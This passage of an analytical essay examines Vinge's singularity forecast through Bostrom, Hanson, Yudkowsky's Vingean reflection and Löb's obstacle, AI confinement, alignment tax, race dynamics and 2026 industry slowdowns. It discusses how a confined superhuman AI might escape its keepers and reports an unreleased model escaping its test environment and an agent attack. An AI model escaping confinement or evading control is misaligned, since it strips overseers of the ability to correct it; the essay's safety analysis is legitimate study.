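Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three different claims, which he called verticality (extremely fast technological progress), superintelligence (the creation of greater-than-human minds), and unpredictability (nobody can know what follows). The first two could be true without the third. Bostrom asked whether that would mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He did not mind which answer people chose, as long as they stopped misunderstanding one another.

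His main complaint was that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after superintelligence and have no way to find out more. People would then have no reason to try to improve the outcome, which is the problem with Vinge's advice to choose good starting conditions.

Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences had to compete, he thought economic reasoning could be used to predict part of their behaviour. Above all, he thought a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and enough power to make the world fit them. He saw no reason for it to rebel and choose a nobler purpose, since the tendency to rebel may be specific to humans. He thought it could turn the matter of the universe into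 park benches without any inconsistency, although he could not imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence to do that.

This led to what he called the track hypothesis. Each set of values the makers might plausibly have defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains the most of what they value. Once a superintelligence with those values is in control, history runs towards that state as if on a track. A forecaster would need to know only which values the most influential people will hold when someone builds the first superintelligence.

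The hypothesis depends on the makers giving the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give it values nobody intended, in which case a forecaster would learn little about the outcome from studying the makers. He also accepted that knowing the values might not be enough to predict the outcome. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible might not be able to calculate what the universe would then contain, and would have little idea of what living there would be like.

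Bostrom's prediction about space is more definite, and it conflicts with one of Vinge's ideas. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and Vinge had suggested that advanced ones might be too strange for people to interact with. If Bostrom was right, an older civilisation nearby would have spread far enough to be noticed. In his reply, Vinge said that self-destruction would explain the lack of signs better than the Singularity would. The lack of signs cannot settle their disagreement, because astronomers would also find none if no superintelligence had ever existed within range.

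### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that understanding does not depend on a creature's place on a single scale of intelligence. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. People have general language, which can express an enormous range of ideas, so they can learn from others' explanations what they did not discover themselves. He added that even a quite stupid computer program can use almost any idea if a person spells it out in enough detail.

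He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had come to understand fairly well after only a few years of serious work. Like Sullivan, he pointed out that groups understand things no member does, so one person's limited memory need not limit what humanity can understand. He expected the future to remain "a fog of possibilities" that thickens with distance, rather than become a wall. He also thought the word "unknowable" did harm, because some of Vinge's admirers used it to rebuke anyone who tried to analyse what would come next.

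Hanson is right that general language separates people from goldfish, but people who could follow an explanation in principle might not have time to do so. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain, someone who checked one operation every second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of computation. People would therefore depend on summaries. A superhuman mind could supply them, but people might be unable to check their accuracy, and some ideas might lose their meaning when shortened. Hanson mainly claimed that people could understand the general nature of a new mind, and his argument works much better for that than for the mind's particular plans.

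Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals but drew a different conclusion. Though insects probably do not understand anything, he asked whether their built-in model of the world predicts people well enough for the insects' purposes. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, which helps it because some people try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years without knowing what a human is. By the same reasoning, people might miss nearly everything about superhuman behaviour and still predict the aspects that matter to them.

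Finney's insects are a slightly misleading sample, since he chose ones that had done well. Natural selection tuned their behaviour over many generations by killing the individuals whose behaviour did not work. Their models of people also fail when people do something new, such as spraying an insecticide. People would have to adjust to superhuman minds within a generation or two, though unlike insects they can reason about a danger before it kills them. Finney's point refutes the claim that a lesser creature can predict nothing about a greater one. It is less reassuring about survival, because a species can flourish while people swat millions of its members.

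### What Vinge kept

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was ready to defend only the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He also said that a "level-headed view" like Hanson's had seemed more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

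His idea that only the unconscious part of a superhuman being might exceed a human mind fits that view. Such a being would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might be able to talk with it and understand what it wanted, but neither they nor its conscious mind could explain how it reached its conclusions.

The milder claim is easier to believe than the strong one but much harder to test, since Vinge gave no way to measure how understandable a form of progress is. It also allows for the kind of planning Bostrom wanted. Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his intuition, and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

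Vinge had already suggested one quite definite prediction. Superhuman minds would be able to achieve any goal a person could state, provided someone could measure objectively whether it had been achieved. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave examples of clear goals that nobody could ever reach, and Vinge accepted them. These examples still leave open the possibility that someone could foresee what a superhuman mind will accomplish without foreseeing how.

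### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky developed this idea and named it after Vinge. A chess player who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of its moves. The *event horizon thesis* article on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, applies the same argument to a superintelligence, and notes that the argument does not rule out every prediction.

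Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its exact moves, but they knew that it would try to win. As LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, an observer of a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result. Suppose a weaker player guesses each of a chess program's moves correctly one time in five. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.2⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁸. But if the program is rated 700 Elo points above the player, the player can still expect it to score about 98 points in 100 games.

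In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move so unusual that a commentator at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Someone who knew only that AlphaGo was the stronger player would have predicted the winner better than an expert who judged that move by the normal standards of good play.

These predictions work because the observer knows the program's goal and that it is the stronger player. If two evenly matched superhuman minds had opposite goals, an observer could predict neither their moves nor the result. If people were wrong about a superhuman mind's goal, they would confidently predict the wrong outcome because of its skill. The method therefore needs the same information as Bostrom's track hypothesis.

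Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable when an observer cannot consider all its possible strategies, and so cannot say sharply what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a beginner, but its behavior off the board is easy to contain, because the beginner knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A mind that acted in the physical world would have no such limit. A medieval general might have listed everything an enemy could do with horses, ships and siege engines, and still have left out aircraft. The general could have predicted defeat by a modern army only after learning that such an army was possible.

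### Vingean reflection and Löb's theorem

The same uncertainty affects a machine that designs a more intelligent successor. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the reference site Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped to found, states that the designer must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. The designer can still reason about the successor in general terms. For example, it might show that the successor will check any action for safety before taking it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

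Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). Their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes it alongside decision theory among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

The simplest formal approach uses proofs. Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that finds proofs faster but uses the same system and follows the same rule. Since the agent cannot list the successor's future actions, it needs a general guarantee:

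If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

This causes a problem, even though the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system such as T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves X, then X" only when it can also prove X.

His theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

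1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X".
2. Make a new system by adding to T the assumption that X is false. The new system can infer that T does not prove X.
3. If T does not prove X, then assuming that X is false causes no contradiction. The new system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the new system must be inconsistent. Assuming that X is false thus leads to a contradiction in T, and this amounts to a proof of X in T.

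The agent can therefore get the guarantee only for actions it can already prove safe one at a time. To use the guarantee, the agent would have to know in advance which actions its successor would consider, and it cannot know this about a successor more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), along with some partial ways around it. One is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. Repeating this step ten times gives T₁₀, and an agent that starts with T₁₀ can have a line of ten successors. Each has a weaker system than the one before, and the last cannot approve another in this way, so the method does not allow the open-ended self-improvement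 that Good had in mind.

Too much trust causes a different failure. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. It may leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. If every version trusts the next completely, each can justify waiting another day, and no version ever presses the button. A solution must let an agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it accepts this reasoning.

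In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made some progress by using probabilities in place of proofs. They described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns, in the long run, to trust its own future estimates. The method is far too slow to use. It also deals with beliefs, so it does not show how an agent could trust a successor's actions.

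Löb's theorem is certain, and it implies that a consistent agent of this type cannot approve an equally trusting successor by proving the general guarantee in the system they share. Nobody has proved that safe self-improvement is impossible, or that no other formal method will work. The theorem also does not prevent an AI company from building a more capable model, because companies do not wait for a proof of the guarantee. They test a new model, and the tests give them evidence about the situations they thought to include.

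## Whether it can be prevented, confined or made safer

If nobody can prove that a more capable machine will be safe, the cautious course is not to build it. Vinge doubted that people would show this restraint, and he was more confident about which safeguards would fail than about how people could survive.

### The competition argument

Vinge argued that advances in automation give such an advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He mentioned Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids machines that imitate the human mind, and expected real laws of this kind to fail. Good came to a similar view. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

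By then Vinge was a little more careful about inevitability. The novelist David Brin had suggested that humanity might retreat into a traditional society that discouraged risky research. Vinge did not call this impossible, though he expected such a world to suffer repeated collapses. He also warned that many persuasive ideologies claim to be both good and inevitable, whether or not they are true. The warning applies to his own essay, in which he offered little evidence that bans fail.

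The historical evidence is mixed. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and helped to negotiate a treaty against them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built an enormous programme, much as Vinge would have predicted, but most countries never tried to match it. Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspectors can look for the large plants that produce bomb material, which helps. Leading AI models also need large data centres, although better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

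In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year. They gave up little by pausing, because no industry yet depended on the technique. Bans on embryo editing are also fairly easy to keep, since a government that broke them would have to wait decades for the children to grow up. Neither technology promised both quick profits and a military lead, as AI does.

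The researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often give up valuable technologies, and that a race makes sense only if the winner benefits. Her second point bears on Vinge's claim that progress would continue even if governments were in "deadly fear". Suppose two countries could each build a superhuman machine. If people keep control of it, the country that builds it first gains 100 points and the other loses 50. If people lose control, both countries lose 1,000. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first. The table gives one country's average result.

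| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | It builds alone | Only its rival builds | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 89 | −60 | 15 |
| 20% | 0 | −120 | −240 | −180 |

At a 1% risk, a country does better to build whether or not its rival does, so a ban would not last. Once the risk passes about 9%, a country no longer gains by breaking a ban that its rival keeps. At 20%, for example, it does better to build only if it expects its rival to build.

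The points are invented, but they illustrate a possibility Vinge left out, that governments afraid of the machine would have a reason to keep a ban if they could check on one another. His argument is strongest when governments cannot inspect one another or disagree about the danger, since a single government that puts the risk at 1% could restart the race.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach. Employees of leading AI companies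 also called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), joined them that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents in July could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that one or two extra years of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

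Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, which he considered the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The countries in the table would also need a way to verify such promises before they could trust each other.

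The American government was much less willing to slow down. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The same day he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit what either country builds.

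In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Smaller experiments continued, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

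Anthropic's training delay may have had little effect on progress. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company kept releasing new products. The critic still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

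Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is Vinge's argument about competition. Amodei instead proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume only if China is determined to race.

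The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The United States might therefore be able to regulate AI without an agreement and still keep its lead. This weakens Vinge's argument against a moderate slowdown, but a complete halt would be different, because Chinese companies could eventually catch up on their own.

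An agreement would not be easy. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. China has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, and OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan does not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or explain what would happen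 to a company that broke the rules.

These events fit Vinge's view of a halt better than his view of competition in general. Companies accepted temporary delays without knowing that their rivals would do the same, but none gave up the goal. His claim has no deadline, so a delay cannot refute it. Technical failure would not refute it either, because he said only that the Singularity will happen if it can. It would be strong evidence against him if every capable country kept a ban for a decade or more after engineers had learned how to build a superhuman machine. It would be weaker evidence against him if one leading country stopped for several years and its rivals stopped too instead of overtaking it.

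### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's replies

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), agreed that superhuman machines would arrive soon and could threaten people. Vinge summarised Drexler's solution as surrounding the machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge considered this Good's docile machine "with a dose of caution", and thought neither rules nor barriers would last.

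Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being shut in their own home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that the prisoner, given some years to think, would get free.

Vinge's thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters keep the machine running. Extra time helps only if a way out exists and the prisoner can learn enough to find it. However, people would build such a machine to use its answers, and each answer they act on gives it some influence over the outside world. A completely isolated machine would be much safer but would have no value. The thought experiment gives a good reason not to depend on confinement for long, though it does not prove that confinement must fail.

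The rules Vinge had in mind were the laws that Isaac Asimov, another science-fiction writer, invented to make fictional robots harmless and obedient. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. He still found the idea attractive, because a servant with a thousand times a person's abilities could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left for itself. He added that he might wish to become such a being himself.

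Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could have superhuman ability in every field without building one superhuman agent that covers them all. They would use many separate AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might design a bridge and another check the design, and neither would need long-term aims. Such services could also develop new AI, with people deciding what to build.

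This partly answers both of Vinge's objections. A service without plans of its own is less like a prisoner, and it can be an excellent product even if its task is narrow. The main counterargument is again competition. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems that act on their own will outperform those that only advise, because they don't have to wait for a person at every step. The spread of AI agents since then supports his argument, although most still work on tasks set by people.

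### Does safety cost performance?

The "alignment tax" is AI researchers' term for the ability, time or money lost in making a system safe. Vinge's objection to rules assumes that this tax is high. Early experiments with language models suggested that it might be small. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models on people's judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of one such model, with 1.3 billion adjustable values, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training.

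In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training made small models worse at standard tests and large ones slightly better. In these cases competition favoured the better-behaved model, because customers want a program that does what they ask.

Rules that protect other people can make a program less useful to its users, including honest ones. A program that refuses to help with cyberattacks may also refuse an honest security engineer by mistake. Safety checks also take time. In stock-market documents quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If so, a rule that people must be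 able to follow what a model is doing would restrict the strongest models most, which is the loss of ability Vinge expected from safety rules.

Amodei argues that companies can also compete to be safe, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that this works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

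A high alignment tax favours dangerous machines only if someone can sell or use a machine without built-in safety rules. A law that forced every developer to include those rules would remove that advantage. Vinge's case against building rules into the machine therefore depends on his earlier claim that laws against dangerous machines will fail.

### Extinction, servitude and the best case

Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad" and that people might die out. He repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens. But Vinge suspected that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility.

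Vinge imagined a world that still needed minds of roughly human ability, to run machines or to serve as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might resemble people but be so dedicated to one task that a doctor today would consider them mentally ill. These could be the closest thing to humans left. Whether this would be worse than extinction depends largely on whether such minds could suffer, which Vinge did not discuss. Their owners might prefer simpler software that did the same work without a humanlike mind.

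Michael Nielsen suggested in 1998 that superhuman minds might not dominate people, just as people do not really dominate bacteria. Vinge found this plausible. Such minds might prefer to live somewhere people cannot, such as the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He worried, however, that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind in places people use, and that these could endanger even people who posed no threat to the greatest minds.

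In the best case Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and the memory of their origins would soften any injustice. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even appear to be the masters. Progress would continue through a golden age, and lives might last as long as the universe could support them. Unaltered people would still depend on the goodwill of beings they could not control, and appearing to be in charge would not protect them if that goodwill ended.

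### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge hoped that such goodwill might follow the Meta-Golden Rule, which he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The ordinary Golden Rule concerns equals, who can often return a kindness or punish a cruelty. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, people would be kind to animals in the hope that superhuman minds would be kind to people, but the animals cannot repay the kindness and the superhuman minds have received none.

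This is why Vinge found the payoff "so hard to articulate" in the terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do. Suppose kindness to animals costs people c, and kindness from superhuman minds would be worth b to them. Let p be the chance of receiving that kindness if people are kind themselves, and q the chance if they are not. The rule pays only if

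(p − q) × b > c.

If superhuman minds ignore how people treat animals, p equals q and people make the sacrifice for nothing, however large b is.

Vinge said that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He suggested a different benefit: if people managed to follow it, their success would be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in the universe. That evidence would not make other minds any kinder. People's behaviour might influence superhuman minds if those minds grew out of human ones or learned from human examples, because they could then adopt human habits. In that case p would be larger than q, and people could benefit from following the rule.

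### Is intelligence amplification safer?

Vinge hoped that IA would be safer than AI, partly because superhuman minds that began as people would be the most likely to keep human habits. People would take part in the change, and their successors would remember having been human. By 2005 he had added that amplified researchers might be able to keep up as events accelerated, and that networks would let many thoughtful people watch and advise.

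Someone who read a draft of the 1993 essay warned of a "sinister elite." Vinge thought much of people's evolved aggression was unnecessary in a world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. His friend Mike Gannis later joked about the danger, saying that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and pointing to himself.

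A machine built from scratch might not inherit this aggression or human sympathy. Today's language models, however, learn from human writing, which contains plenty of both. Developers can test thousands of copies of a model and change or delete the ones that behave badly, which would be wrong to do to people. IA has the advantage that societies have long experience of restraining powerful people through laws, elections and rivals. But those restraints depend on no person being vastly more capable than everyone else, so they would weaken as amplification grew stronger.

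In 2005, Vinge thought nobody could ban secret military research into IA, so governments should encourage public research. He also thought as many people as possible should share the benefits. Small improvements available to almost everyone look safer than a large one for a few, but they would not remove the danger from AI.

Secret military research was also part of the disaster that worried Vinge most in 1998. He thought even a war with weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technological progress, but he wrote that a hard takeoff during an arms race "might be a real extinction event". Both countries in his story expect the winner's lead to be permanent, so coming second seems as bad as losing control of the machine.

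That belief makes it much harder to wait. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a country does better to wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will wait too. If coming second means losing 1,000 points instead of 50, it needs to be about 79% sure that its rival will wait.

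## The forecast of 2005 to 2030

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, or by March 2023. In the body of the essay, he wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence to actually be created within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

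Readers often merge these statements, though people can have the means to build something years before they build it. In *Deep Dive* (2023), for example, a blogger took the essay to place the event itself around 2023. If a company creates a superhuman mind in 2029 with the kinds of chips and training methods that existed in 2023, Vinge will have been right about the means. The thirty years ended about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so it is at least arguable that the means existed by then. The abstract's second prediction, that the human era would end "shortly after", had not come true by December 2026.

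### Platt's complaint and the basis for the dates

Vinge gave calendar years because Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer and journalist, had complained to him privately that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Someone can repeat a forecast of "within thirty years" forever without being wrong, a problem Vinge called a "relative-time ambiguity". He avoided it again when Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, asked whether he still expected the Singularity within 20 to 30 years. A yes would have moved the deadline to as late as 2041, but Vinge answered that he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030.

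Platt had good reason to complain. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, and both forecasts failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The middle of Vinge's range was about 25 years away when he wrote, and he also mentioned viewing these events from a distance of twenty years. Both figures fall within that common range, although he gave a better reason for his timing than most forecasters did.

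In the NASA text, Vinge based the forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he dropped the word "largely" from the shorter version. This trend can only suggest when computers will match the brain's raw power. Vinge added time for software but never said how much. In an interview for Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, published in 2007, he was more cautious about what the trend supported. He said that Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, together with another decade or two of Moore's Law, made "very interesting A.I. developments" plausible before 2030, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a superhuman mind.

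In his April 2005 talk, Vinge told computer professionals not to trust any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several futures. He based three of his own four scenarios on different outcomes for Moore's Law: collapse, levelling off and continued growth, only the last of which led to the Singularity.

### What would count as the event

Judging the forecast requires deciding which abilities matter. In 1993 Vinge's criterion was "greater than human intelligence". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he described beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that made great discoveries in physics but wrote poor novels might meet the first criterion but would fail the second.

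He was also vague about whom such a being had to surpass. A machine can be more capable than an average adult and still be worse than the best specialist in every field. Even one that was better than every individual specialist might be less capable than a large research institute. Vinge also didn't say who would judge whether a machine was superhuman. His 1998 list of outcomes put a Singularity that nobody could recognise in the same category as no Singularity at all, which he called "the null". Hanson eventually complained, in a remark Lorrey (1998) quoted in a reply, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

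The same confusion returned in July 2026, when Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. The AI critic Gary Marcus also rejected Altman's claim in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and added that nobody knows what "singularity" means. Vinge never listed learning on the job as a requirement, but adding it is reasonable, because a researcher who couldn't learn from last month's work would struggle to finish a long project.

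### How Vinge held to the dates

Vinge kept the same dates for 25 years and gradually attached conditions to them. In his 2003 note, he still considered the range "reasonable". In September 2005, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe. He joked to Reason that he would stand by his claim that it would not happen before 2005, and said it might not happen at all. In March 2008 he told the interviewer David Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that progress since 1993 had continued "without too many great surprises". In his IEEE Spectrum article that June, he kept 2030 as the latest date, provided the world avoided disasters such as nuclear war.

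The following year, in an interview with Raymond McCauley (*Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, 2009), Vinge formally amended the forecast to exclude catastrophes. He thought pure AI had been "in eclipse" but that the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some surprises. Vinge (2010) told AI researchers that events were still on schedule. The surprise came in 2012 from a contest-winning neural network, which its designers had trained on two graphics cards made for video games rather than on a supercomputer.

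The last version is in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), where Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, provided it was possible and no catastrophe intervened. If it has not arrived by then, that would not quite refute him, because it might turn out to be impossible, but he would clearly have been wrong if it arrived in 2040.

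Vinge never said how unlikely an event had to be to surprise him. Suppose he gave a 10% chance to superhuman intelligence arriving before 2005, 10% to it arriving after 2030 or never, and spread the other 80% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By the end of 2017, half of those years had passed without an arrival. That left 40% inside the range and 10% after it, so the chance of an arrival by 2030 was 40/50, or 80%. If there is still no arrival by the end of 2026, the four remaining years hold 80% × 4/26, or about 12.3%. The chance of an arrival by 2030 is then 12.3/22.3, or about 55%.

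Someone who started with these numbers and learned only that the Singularity had not yet happened should therefore no longer be very surprised if Vinge's forecast turned out to be wrong. This reasoning does not estimate the real chance, because it leaves out his hardware argument, which favours the later years of the range, and recent progress in AI, which is evidence that the event may be close.

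### Checking the signs

Among several signs of an approaching Singularity, Vinge expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs" and leave the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Old predictions of technological unemployment would then finally come true. Instead, American payrolls grew from about 110 million people in 1993 to about 159 million in 2025, even though the mathematics and design programs that Vinge gave as early examples had long been standard tools.

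AI may have begun to change this for some workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, 2025) found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be correct, because a loss of junior jobs in a few occupations barely changes national figures. Economists disagree about how much of the loss AI caused, since many technology companies cut hiring when interest rates rose.

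If a small elite were producing far more with machines, economic growth should also have sped up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* looked for this acceleration in American figures from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, because of a housing bubble, and in 2021, because of the recovery from the pandemic. The figures stop before AI agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about the most recent systems. They show that Vinge's "true technological unemployment" had not arrived by the end of his thirty-year period.

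He also expected ideas to spread faster. He thought a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but about eighteen months by 1993. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Products do spread faster now. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. But the transformer, the network design it depends on, was more than five years old by then, and researchers had known the basic method for training such networks since the 1980s. The idea of the Singularity also spread slowly. In 2008, 25 years after his *Omni* column, Vinge told Orban that the idea had made little conscious impression on society at large.

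Whether the hardware curves continued depends on which hardware one measures. In September 2005, a contributor to Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* saw signs that Moore's Law was slowing and would eventually "grind to a halt". Chip makers could no longer make a single processor core much faster, so they had begun to put several cores on each chip, which made software harder to write. This described single cores well, as their clock speeds have risen fairly little since. But training a neural network consists largely of calculations that thousands of cores can do at once, so the change affected AI developers much less than most programmers.

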